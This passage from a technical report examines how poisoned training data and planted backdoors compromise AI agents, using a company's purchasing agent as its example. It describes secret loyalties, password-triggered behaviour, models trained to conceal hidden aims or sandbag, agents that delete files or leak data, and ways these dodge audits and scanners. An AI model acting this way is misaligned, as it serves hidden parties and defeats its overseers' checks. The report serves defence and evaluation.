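Dang's team had another AI model check the filtered traces for any hint of destruction. The model removed one of 1,200 traces, and the students' average rate of destructive choices did not fall. The team doesn't know how the habit passed to the students. One possible explanation is that the earlier filter, which removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's traces, left a selection of tasks containing a pattern that no single trace shows. In larger models the filter removed much less and the habit still passed on, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation.

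Dixit's experiment supports the same conclusion. Removing every harmful action from the traces barely changed the rate of leaking, which was 24.6% afterwards, while traces written as harmless from the start gave 15.5%. Something in the remaining steps must have affected the rate, but Dixit could not tell whether it was the choice of tools and words or the order of the steps.

Evidence is weakening that the effect requires a shared base model, a requirement that would protect a company buying traces from a vendor that uses a different model. Dixit's traces came from Google's Gemini and affected Meta's Llama. Dang's team passed the deletion habit from a Llama teacher to three Qwen students, though less convincingly. The students chose a destructive action 25.5% of the time on average, against 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of the three did so less often than the original.

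In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into a deliberate attack that plants a chosen attitude in a model through otherwise ordinary training data. They report that the attack works whichever models produce the data and train on it. It survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They could also use it to plant behaviour that appears only after a password. They conclude that developers need to examine the trained model as well as the data.

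By reading a vendor's traces, the pump maker can catch a planted payment or a leak to a strange address, but it can't establish that the traces are safe to learn from. It would also want to know which model produced them and what instructions that model had. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks. For example, the company could give a purchasing agent a late delivery, allow it to either cancel the order or phone the supplier, and see which the agent tends to choose.

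### Experiments on loyalty to an outside party

An attacker might want an agent that serves somebody other than its owner, in whatever way the situation allows. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls this a secret loyalty: a model advances the interests of a particular person, company or state without telling its operators or users. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes such models in its summary *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* by how broad a range of situations activates the loyalty and how freely the model chooses what to do about it. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and payload is narrow in both respects.

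In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report building what they describe as the first working examples of models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it.

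Testers who did not know whom the model favoured failed to find the loyalty by questioning it (*Cleaning data and scanning models* deals with such audits). Checking the training data worked better. The team had another AI model rate the conversations in samples of 100 for concerning signs. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are very small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker using subliminal methods might evade such a check.

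The experiment also gives some support to the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Lamerton and Roger added clean conversations to cut the poison's share from 12.5% to about 3%, while keeping the amount of training on poison roughly constant. The loyalty appeared in 55.5–64.5% of the test conversations, with no clear downward trend as the share fell.

But the loyalty was hard to teach and rather fragile. The 7-billion-parameter model learned a simple backdoor from fewer than 1,000 examples, but needed the full set of about 60,000 to learn the loyalty. The models trained on diluted poison almost never showed the loyalty when an automated auditor talked to them, even if the auditor knew exactly what to look for. These models were chatbots that gave advice, and nobody has yet demonstrated an agent that chooses its actions over a long task to benefit a hidden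 party.

A simpler kind of bias needs far less data. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who slips 10 bad examples into a fine-tuning set of about 1,000, so that the model inserts a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it does a certain kind of creative writing. With the version of the attack that worked best on each model, 11 of 12 open models did this more than 70% of the time, but the average over all versions was 38.8%. The planted word appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard tests hardly changed. Mentioning a country in a poem is very different from favouring it in a decision, though. The closest evidence for a purchasing agent is still the experiment by Lai and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to recommend one brand of 3D printer.

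### The argument about strategic loyalty

Larger fears rest more on argument than on experiment. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who plants a secret loyalty in an advanced AI system, which then helps the attacker seize power. Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it has limited confidence in the conclusions. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* adds a version of Thompson's compiler problem, in which a secretly loyal system that does AI research tampers with its successors' training so that they share its loyalty.

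Researchers have worried about AI systems with hidden goals for more than a decade, so critics have asked what is new about secret loyalties. A LessWrong post on secret loyalties and other hidden motives argues that the usual worry is about goals that arise by accident, whereas someone creates a secret loyalty on purpose. This difference could help defenders in one way, because an attacker has to gain access to the training process and may leave evidence behind.

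*How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post from May 2026, takes a more sceptical view, arguing that defenders have stronger tools against an AI than against a human sleeper agent, who can think in private, keep secret notes and meet accomplices unobserved. The post accepts that a model's ability to scheme might outgrow the methods for detecting it. The argument about stronger tools seems right for a company that runs its own agent and keeps full records, but it is less true for one that rents an agent from a vendor and sees only the finished work.

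Another LessWrong post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, argued in October 2025 that a secret loyalty in the models of that time would give an attacker nothing valuable. The argument concerned attackers who want power over a country, and may still hold for them. But a dishonest supplier would need much less from an agent that already places the pump maker's orders.

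## Cleaning data and scanning models

An organisation can look for poison in the training data, in the model's weights, or in what the model writes and does. Its options depend on how it got its agent. If the pump maker fine-tunes a downloaded model on traces it has bought, it has both the traces and the weights. If it rents an agent from a vendor, it sees only the outputs and has to rely on the vendor to check the training data and weights.

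### Provenance records and filters

A provenance record lists where each file in a dataset came from, who or what produced it, and what anyone has changed since. Cryptographic hashes, which some image datasets adopted after Carlini's warning, can show that a file still matches the record, but not that it was clean to begin with, so a dishonest vendor's traces would pass. The record is more useful after someone finds poisoned data. If the pump maker finds a planted payment in one vendor's traces, it can identify every model it trained on those traces and retrain the models without them.

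Draganov and colleagues tested whether filters could find poisoned examples that planted an attitude in a model, under conditions that unusually favoured the filters. To make the poisoned data, they had a teacher model that secretly favoured a chosen country, person or religion answer ordinary requests, then removed every answer that visibly referred to that subject. They told GPT-5.1-mini exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, and had it screen the remaining examples. They also tried comparing word frequencies and training a classifier on known poison. The classifier chose among five classes and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. None of the defences consistently stopped the attack, although GPT-5.1-mini and the word-frequency comparison did stop more conventional poisoning.

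In most of these tests, every answer in the dataset came from the biased teacher. When the team mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the poison's share, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. By contrast, Souly's team had found that the number of poisoned examples mattered for backdoors. If Draganov's result holds more widely, a company can reduce this risk by buying from several vendors, because one vendor's bias would be diluted by the other vendors' traces. Draganov's team measured how often a model named the promoted subject as its favourite, so the effect on an agent's actions is unknown.

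### Rewriting the training text

A developer who can't tell which training examples are poisoned can rewrite all of them. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model do this before fine-tuning, hoping to remove triggers and harmful content. For each example, a search system finds the most similar texts in a collection the developer knows to be harmless. The rewriting model receives these texts, the example and an instruction to produce a safe version. The developer then trains only on the rewritten examples.

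Halloran and Bhatt tested the method on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five known backdoor attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. The table shows the average attack success rate for several defences. The times cover rewriting, training and testing for one attack on the largest model.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
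| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| A modified fine-tuning method | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| Screening the model's words as it writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

With the best of these defences, the backdoor still worked on almost one in three triggered requests. Rewriting with harmless examples also helped against poison that has no trigger. Without rewriting, 100 harmful examples among 5,000 raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%. Rewriting reduced this to 33.4%, while plain paraphrasing made no difference. Rewriting an ordinary training set did not lower the models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks.

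All these attacks taught the model to give harmful answers, which a rewriting model can recognise. A trace in which a purchasing agent orders from the wrong supplier contains nothing offensive, and a faithful rewrite would keep the wrong supplier. Graf's team found that rewriting web text left about two-thirds of planted false claims in place, and paraphrasing did not stop Draganov's attack either. Traces are also harder to rewrite than prose, because commands and order numbers must stay unchanged for the trace to make sense. Halloran and Bhatt did not test their method on agents.

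### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Halloran and Bhatt also prove a theorem about their method. If *B* is the set of harmless texts, *x*⁺ is a text rewritten with harmless examples and *x*⁻ is one rewritten without them, then

Pr(*x*⁺ ∈ *B*) > Pr(*x*⁻ ∈ *B*)

The theorem says that one way of rewriting is safer than the other. It sets no limit on how often an attack can succeed.

A certified defence does set a limit. One design, which researchers have developed mainly for classifiers, assigns each training example to one of *k* separate parts, based only on the example's own contents. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every decision. Since each example is in only one part, *r* poisoned examples can corrupt at most *r* models. Each corrupted model can take one vote from the winning option and give it to the runner-up. If the winner has *n*₁ votes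 and the runner-up has *n*₂, the poison can't have changed the decision as long as

*n*₁ − *n*₂ > 2*r*

This holds whatever the poison looks like, so nobody has to recognise it. However, it can require many models. Suppose the pump maker has 20,000 traces and wants protection against 100 poisoned ones, enough to compromise Boisvert's shop agent. The winning option would need a lead of more than 200 votes, which requires at least 201 models, all voting the same way. Each model would learn from only about 100 traces, and the company would have to run all 201 for every decision.

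Voting also suits choices, such as which supplier to use, better than writing tasks, because the models would hardly ever write the same email. If the models all start from the same downloaded model, a backdoor in it would affect every vote. The guarantee doesn't cover this, because it applies only to the data that the developer has split.

### Microsoft's scanner for model files

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) gave up formal guarantees to build a scanner that can check large numbers of downloaded models. It needs the model's files but not its training data or prior knowledge of the trigger. The researchers had found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that created the backdoor.

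The scanner works in four steps. First, it gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue from there, under 510 different settings. A backdoored model will often reproduce pieces of its poisoned training data. Second, the scanner groups these outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring. Third, it places each candidate string *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

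score(*x*) = average over prompts of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence]

The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. The entropy term measures how varied the model's possible continuations are, and the divergence term measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. A real trigger tends to lower all three terms, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and switches to a narrow range of unusual outputs. In the fourth step, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

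The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed response to the trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. When it missed a model, it had either failed to extract the trigger from the outputs or not ranked it among the top ten.

It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, whereas the weight-based detector in Boisvert's experiments flagged almost every clean task. With only 13 models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. For the pump maker, a false alarm would only mean choosing another model. But Siddiq's team counted 2.1 million models on Hugging Face, and a repository of that size would get 21,000 false alarms even at a rate of 1%.

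The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of it is often enough to set off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports backdoors that responded to words other than the planted ones.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The fourth step requires a way to measure bad behaviour, and the researchers used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. A payload that sends a plausible order to the wrong firm would require a new measure.

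The first step may also fail when the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, so this did not fully test the scanner.

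A company that has a model's weights can also monitor the model's internal activity as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers, called probes, detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. The probes gave a triggered case a higher suspicion score than a clean one in more than 99% of pairs. However, Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found this kind of detection unreliable and heavily dependent on the poison rate.

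### Searching for triggers with thousands of candidates

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test collection for *ToxScreen*, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

The simplest search worked best. The team tried about 24,000 random vocabulary items on each model and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three searches that were more sophisticated, adjusting a text step by step to provoke the behaviour, never found the trigger.

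But the researchers had added the real trigger to the list of candidates. Their result shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. If a trigger consisted of just two items from the same vocabulary, a full search would take 576 million tests.

Many harmless words also provoked the unwanted behaviour. In one 4-billion-parameter model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the verdict. To separate planted triggers from such general weaknesses, Hughes and colleagues measured how an input interacts with the model's weights. Let *B* be the strength of the model's internal signal for a behaviour such as refusal, θ the weights and *x* the input:

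σ₁ = largest singular value of ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with candidate *c* ÷ σ₁ without it

The first quantity is large when small changes to the input strongly affect how the weights control refusal. A planted trigger bypasses the model's refusal mechanism, so the ratio ρ falls. Keeping only candidates with ρ ≤ 0.8 removed most false ones and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

Installing some of the backdoors also shifted a model's score on a truthfulness test by up to 10 percentage points compared with clean fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such a shift as a warning sign, but the defender they describe has no clean version of the model to compare with.

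One backdoor in the collection made a model speak negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up. The researchers consider it the hardest to detect because no single word activates it and the defender has to guess whom it targets. A company may be better placed than a general auditor to find this kind of backdoor. The pump maker has a limited number of suppliers, sites and product lines, and it could test how the agent treats each one.

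### Scanning code models through their outputs

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that needs only a model's outputs. The user names a type of security flaw and supplies 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code in which that flaw might occur. CodeScan adds a word fragment to the end of each piece, lets the model continue, and repeats this with each fragment in a long vocabulary list. If a fragment is the beginning of the attacker's code, a poisoned model will usually write the rest, even without the trigger.

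CodeScan then compares the structure of the 20 continuations, ignoring details such as variable names. It looks for a dominant pattern, for example one that appears in more than five continuations and at least twice as often as any other. The AI model GPT-5 mini then checks whether the pattern contains the flaw.

The main tests covered three types of flaw and 111 models of about 7 billion parameters each, 84 of them poisoned. CodeScan flagged all 84, although the published precision figures imply that it recovered the wrong code from three of them. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models (a 7.4% false-positive rate). A scan took 58 minutes on average. An earlier scanner that looks for repeated wording flagged 19 of the 27 clean models, because ordinary code is full of standard phrases.

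A clean result from CodeScan applies only to the flaws that the user named. It also needs a model that continues code from wherever the user stops, which a rented chat assistant may not do. For a purchasing agent, the approach would need a list of bad actions that a judge could recognise without knowing the background. A payment to an unknown account might qualify, but a slightly worse choice of supplier would not.

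### Comparing a model with its original weights

In November 2026, Microsoft described a technique called Lazarus, in which an attacker edits a finished model's weights directly, without poisoning any data. The edits make rarely active neurons recognise a trigger and produce the attacker's command (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft has not seen any attacker use it.

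Microsoft found that frontier agents can spot such edits when asked to look. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at the company, says that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model is safe. Pogorelec's article gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and again after each update. An organisation can do this only if it knows which base model was used and can get an authentic copy.

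The comparison works because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while an edit of this kind makes large changes in a few places. Fine-tuning on poisoned data would presumably also change the weights broadly, so a checkpoint with a backdoor from poisoned traces could pass the comparison. The pump maker should therefore not treat a pass as evidence that the training data was clean.

### Audits for a hidden aim

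Researchers have also planted a hidden aim in a model and asked auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found that a model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward system. Those three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors who had access only to models' outputs could not identify the models that deliberately did badly on tests.

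Human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

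The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model. The success rate was 58.0% with the most effective additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity were less useful. They helped with some models but slightly lowered the success rate on those trained more thoroughly not to confess. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models.

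Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use, and others distracted it. One tool meant to make the model more honest often led it to admit to faults it did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

In the behaviour most like a backdoor, the model always praised the user's work, but only if the user was a researcher at Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. A tool that made the model write the user's messages as well as its own was more successful, because the imaginary users often claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner relies on a similar effect when it lets a model fill in the user's turn.

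Every model in the main test had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that arise more gradually.

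An auditor's prior knowledge can matter as much as the tools. Lamerton and Roger gave auditors five levels of information, from only the fact that models can have hidden aims to a full description of what to verify. The auditors used five questioning techniques at every level, but the audits failed unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured. Draganov's team found that audits sometimes noticed the attitude the team had planted, but did worse when it appeared only after a password.

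### What access each defence needs

The table leaves a cell blank where the sources give no comparable figure.

| Defence | Access needed | Result in tests | False alarms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Data and its history | – | – | A recorded source may be dishonest |
| AI filter that knows the attack | Training data | Did not reliably stop planted attitudes | – | Poison with no visible sign |
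| Rewriting with harmless examples | Training data | Attack success cut from 74.6% to 30.7% | Flags nothing | Poison that looks like normal work |
| Voting by separately trained models | Training data and control of training | Guaranteed if the lead exceeds 2*r* votes | Flags nothing | Cost, and weaker models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Found 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 models | Triggers without fixed wording |
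| Comparison with original weights | Weights of both models | – | – | Meant for edits, not poisoned data |
| CodeScan | Outputs | Flagged 84 of 84 models | 2 of 27 models | Covers only flaws the user names |
| AI investigator using chat | Outputs | Right in 35.5% of attempts | Not measured | Behaviour limited to rare situations |

A company that rents its agent can use only the last two checks, and CodeScan is relevant only if the agent writes code. The company can still ask the vendor which of the other checks it has run, on which version of the model, and with what results. The answers will go out of date whenever the vendor replaces the model.

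### Removing a backdoor and checking that it has gone

A company that finds a backdoor can most reliably remove it by discarding the model and retraining from a checkpoint and data it has reason to trust. Repairing the existing model is cheaper but less certain. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, while the two-step method that Huang's team tested usually reduced an attack's success rate to below 5%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input text. This training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

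Hughes and colleagues removed parts of their models, expecting a backdoor to take up less of a model than general ability does. For backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads (the components that relate different parts of a text to each other) reduced the backdoors' average success rate from about 21% to 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test.

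The theory did not hold for backdoors that make a model's answers negative. Removing half of the components reduced the backdoors' success rate from 46% to about 26%, and reduced the models' general ability by a similar amount. When the team removed 90%, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, even though the models' knowledge scores had fallen to the level of guessing.

A company that knows the trigger can test whether it still works, but it should also test related triggers. One of Hughes's models had learned to respond to a politician's name, and other politicians' names set off the same behaviour up to 97% of the time. *Lethe* (2025), which presents another removal method, describes backdoors that activate only when several triggers appear together, so testing one trigger alone would miss them.

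Without the trigger, ordinary testing is weak evidence. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 of the pump maker's orders, and the company replays 5,000 old orders through the repaired agent. The chance that even one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

so a clean result would be more likely than not even if the backdoor were fully intact.

The model's internal activity is another kind of evidence, but it is hard to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the response. The traces that Huang's team found in a repaired agent may therefore be harmless remnants. Switching off certain other features did suppress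 the change of language, which is better evidence that those features are part of the backdoor. The researchers could run that test because they knew the triggers, but a company that has just repaired a suspect model usually doesn't know them.

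## Rules, official guidance and limits on what agents may do

No check can prove that a model is free of planted behaviour, so an organisation also has to decide how much harm its agent could do if such behaviour is present. Most official material on this is advice. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its provision on data poisoning does not apply yet.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

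The Act's strictest requirements are for "high-risk" AI systems. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists the areas concerned, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices is also high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the official text (European Commission, *Article 15*), this includes, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The duty falls on the provider, broadly the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

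Purchasing is not among the areas that White & Case list, so the pump maker's agent would probably fall outside Article 15. If the company also used the agent to screen job applicants, Article 15 could apply, and the company might itself become the provider by changing the system's purpose.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market when the relevant rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's underlying model with a newer version would count as a significant change.

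Article 15 covers most poisoning routes, because web text, traces and preference data are all training data, and a downloaded checkpoint is a pre-trained component. A separate paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as could happen if a company retrained an agent on its own past orders. The benchmark attack by Roesner and Kohno fits less well, because it changed an agent's instructions and tools but not its training data. It would probably fall under the general requirement to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses.

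Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test, so it is hard to say how much protection a provider must achieve. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both this article and Article 55, which deals with general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments let some providers meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

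### Advice on securing training data

In May 2025, security agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. The announcement by the US cyber agency CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages these organisations to review the guidance.

The agencies want organisations to record where data came from and to have anyone who changes a dataset sign the new version cryptographically. This also applies to fine-tuning data and human feedback. If a stored dataset fails its certificate check, the organisation should abort the training run and look for changes. The agencies also suggest that buyers ask dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data.

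This advice applies to web text, purchased traces, ratings and downloaded models, but it works best against someone who tampers with data after it leaves an honest supplier. A dishonest vendor can sign traces it has poisoned, and a supplier that has never checked its data for poison can truthfully certify that it knows of none. Signatures would not reveal environment poisoning either, because the developer would be signing a genuine recording of what the teacher agent did.

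For data crawled from the web, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. Someone who runs many sites, as the operators of the Pravda network do, might be able to get an item past that test alone. The agencies also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data if they can't check it. The pump maker could follow this advice in its own fine-tuning, but almost any model it started from would already have been trained on web-crawled data.

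Some of the agencies' advice looks doubtful in light of later experiments. They recommend adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference to the backdoors they tested. It did help against the attitudes that Draganov's team planted. The agencies also suggest that a gradual change in performance probably reflects shifting input data, while an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack. However, a dormant backdoor would cause neither, and an attacker who influenced users' ratings over several months could easily cause a gradual change.

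NIST (2025) had published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues two months earlier, and describes it as voluntary guidance too. The taxonomy covers scraped text, example answers, human feedback and third-party models, but its discussion of poisoned training data for generative AI does not mention tampering while traces are being recorded. Vassilev and colleagues are more open than the agencies about how little defenders can do. They write that poison in a large body of text may be very difficult to detect, and they call protection against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open problem".

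They also list real attacks. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day, and around the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In another case, someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware, to make it misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems were learning from new input after release. None was an agent, but these cases are a reason for a company to take poisoned feedback at least as seriously as the better-studied backdoors.

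### Official guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents from cyber agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has a single sentence on data poisoning in its section on malicious behaviour. It treats downloaded models and tools as third-party components, which organisations should verify and list in a register. It also names "poisoned environments" as a way to compromise an agent, but does not explain how they could affect training.

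The agencies recommend training agents in simulated environments, where the agents can learn the consequences of their actions without doing real damage. Simulation would also make it harder for outsiders to tamper with the recordings, although the agencies do not mention this.

Most of the guidance covers what agents may do once in use, so it applies regardless of how the training data was poisoned. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A company that took this literally might let an agent compare quotes but not place orders.

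Australia has since added to this advice. In June, its Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum for government bodies on agents, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring and a way to halt an agent.

### Limits that work whatever the cause

The principle of least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The purchasing agent might be allowed to read quotes and order from approved suppliers, but not to add a supplier or change a bank account number. The agencies recommend checking permission at every request and using credentials that expire when the job is finished. They also say an agent should never be able to change its own permissions.

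A permission limit is stronger than a written instruction, which the agents tested by Dang and colleagues occasionally disobeyed. An agent whose account can't delete files won't delete them through that account, whatever it has learned.

Sandboxing means running the agent in an isolated environment where it can reach only chosen files and network addresses. A sandbox stopped the Qwen model's upload in Cohere's test. But a sandboxed agent can't look up a new supplier's website unless someone adds the address.

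The agencies want a person to approve each costly or hard-to-reverse action in advance. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent with a backdoor might classify its own harmful action as routine. If the pump maker places 200 orders a week and a buyer spends three minutes on each, approving them all takes ten hours. Approving only the largest tenth takes one hour, but 180 orders go out without review.

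A compromised agent may leave the harmful action out of its report, as in the example from Syros and colleagues, so the buyer should see the original quotes, not just the agent's summary, before giving approval.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents agree. This could save the buyer's time, but agents built on the same poisoned model may all respond to the same trigger. Using an independent model as judge would avoid that problem, though judges' accuracy varied widely in the tests in *Poisoned records of agents at work*.

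Logs can help people notice an agent's action sooner, but they don't prevent it. The agencies recommend storing logs where the agent has no write access and requiring human approval for any request to delete them. The agencies also acknowledge that agents' logs are often long and repetitive, which makes it hard to find what matters.

When someone notices a problem, the company has to withdraw the agent's access quickly. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only at start-up, so an attacker can still reach customers' accounts through it. Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* reports that 60% of organisations can't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent and 63% can't restrict agents to their intended purpose. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in such figures.

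The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that the organisation can go back to one that behaved well. This helps if a recent update introduced the poison, but not if it was in the base model from the start, because the earlier versions then have the same backdoor.

Some actions can't be undone. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and then could not reverse the removal. The Directorate attributed this behaviour to the assistant's pursuit of its goal and did not suggest an attack, but limits on what the assistant could change in the booking system would have helped whether or not there had been one.

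The agencies give no figures for how much harm these measures prevent. A company can at least calculate its largest possible loss from orders that need no approval:

maximum loss to one supplier = daily spending limit × days until someone notices

With a limit of €5,000 per supplier per day, a company that checked its accounts every 20 working days could lose €100,000, or €25,000 if it checked every five.

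### The purchasing agent with and without limits

The joint guidance includes a scenario much like our example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent. This attack does not involve poisoned training data, but a backdoor planted through poisoning could misuse the same access.

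Suppose the pump maker's agent has a planted behaviour, triggered by quotes for one product line. In the first version of the company's system, the agent has the same access as a senior buyer. In the second, it runs in a sandbox, can order only from approved suppliers, and needs a buyer's approval for any order above €5,000. The table shows what several possible payloads would do in each version.

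| Planted action | Broad access | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Download and run a program | The program runs on a company machine | The sandbox blocks the download |
| Send suppliers' prices to an unknown server | The prices leak | The sandbox blocks the connection |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Payments go to the attacker | The agent lacks permission |
| Place a large, unnecessary order | The order goes out | A buyer has to approve it and may notice |
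| Email one supplier's prices to another | The prices leak | The email goes out, since both are approved contacts |
| Choose a slightly dearer approved supplier | The company overpays | The company overpays |

The limits stop actions that a purchasing agent never needs to take, but they do little about the last two, because emailing suppliers and choosing between them are the agent's job. A filter on outgoing email might detect another supplier's price list but would probably miss a single figure in an ordinary message.

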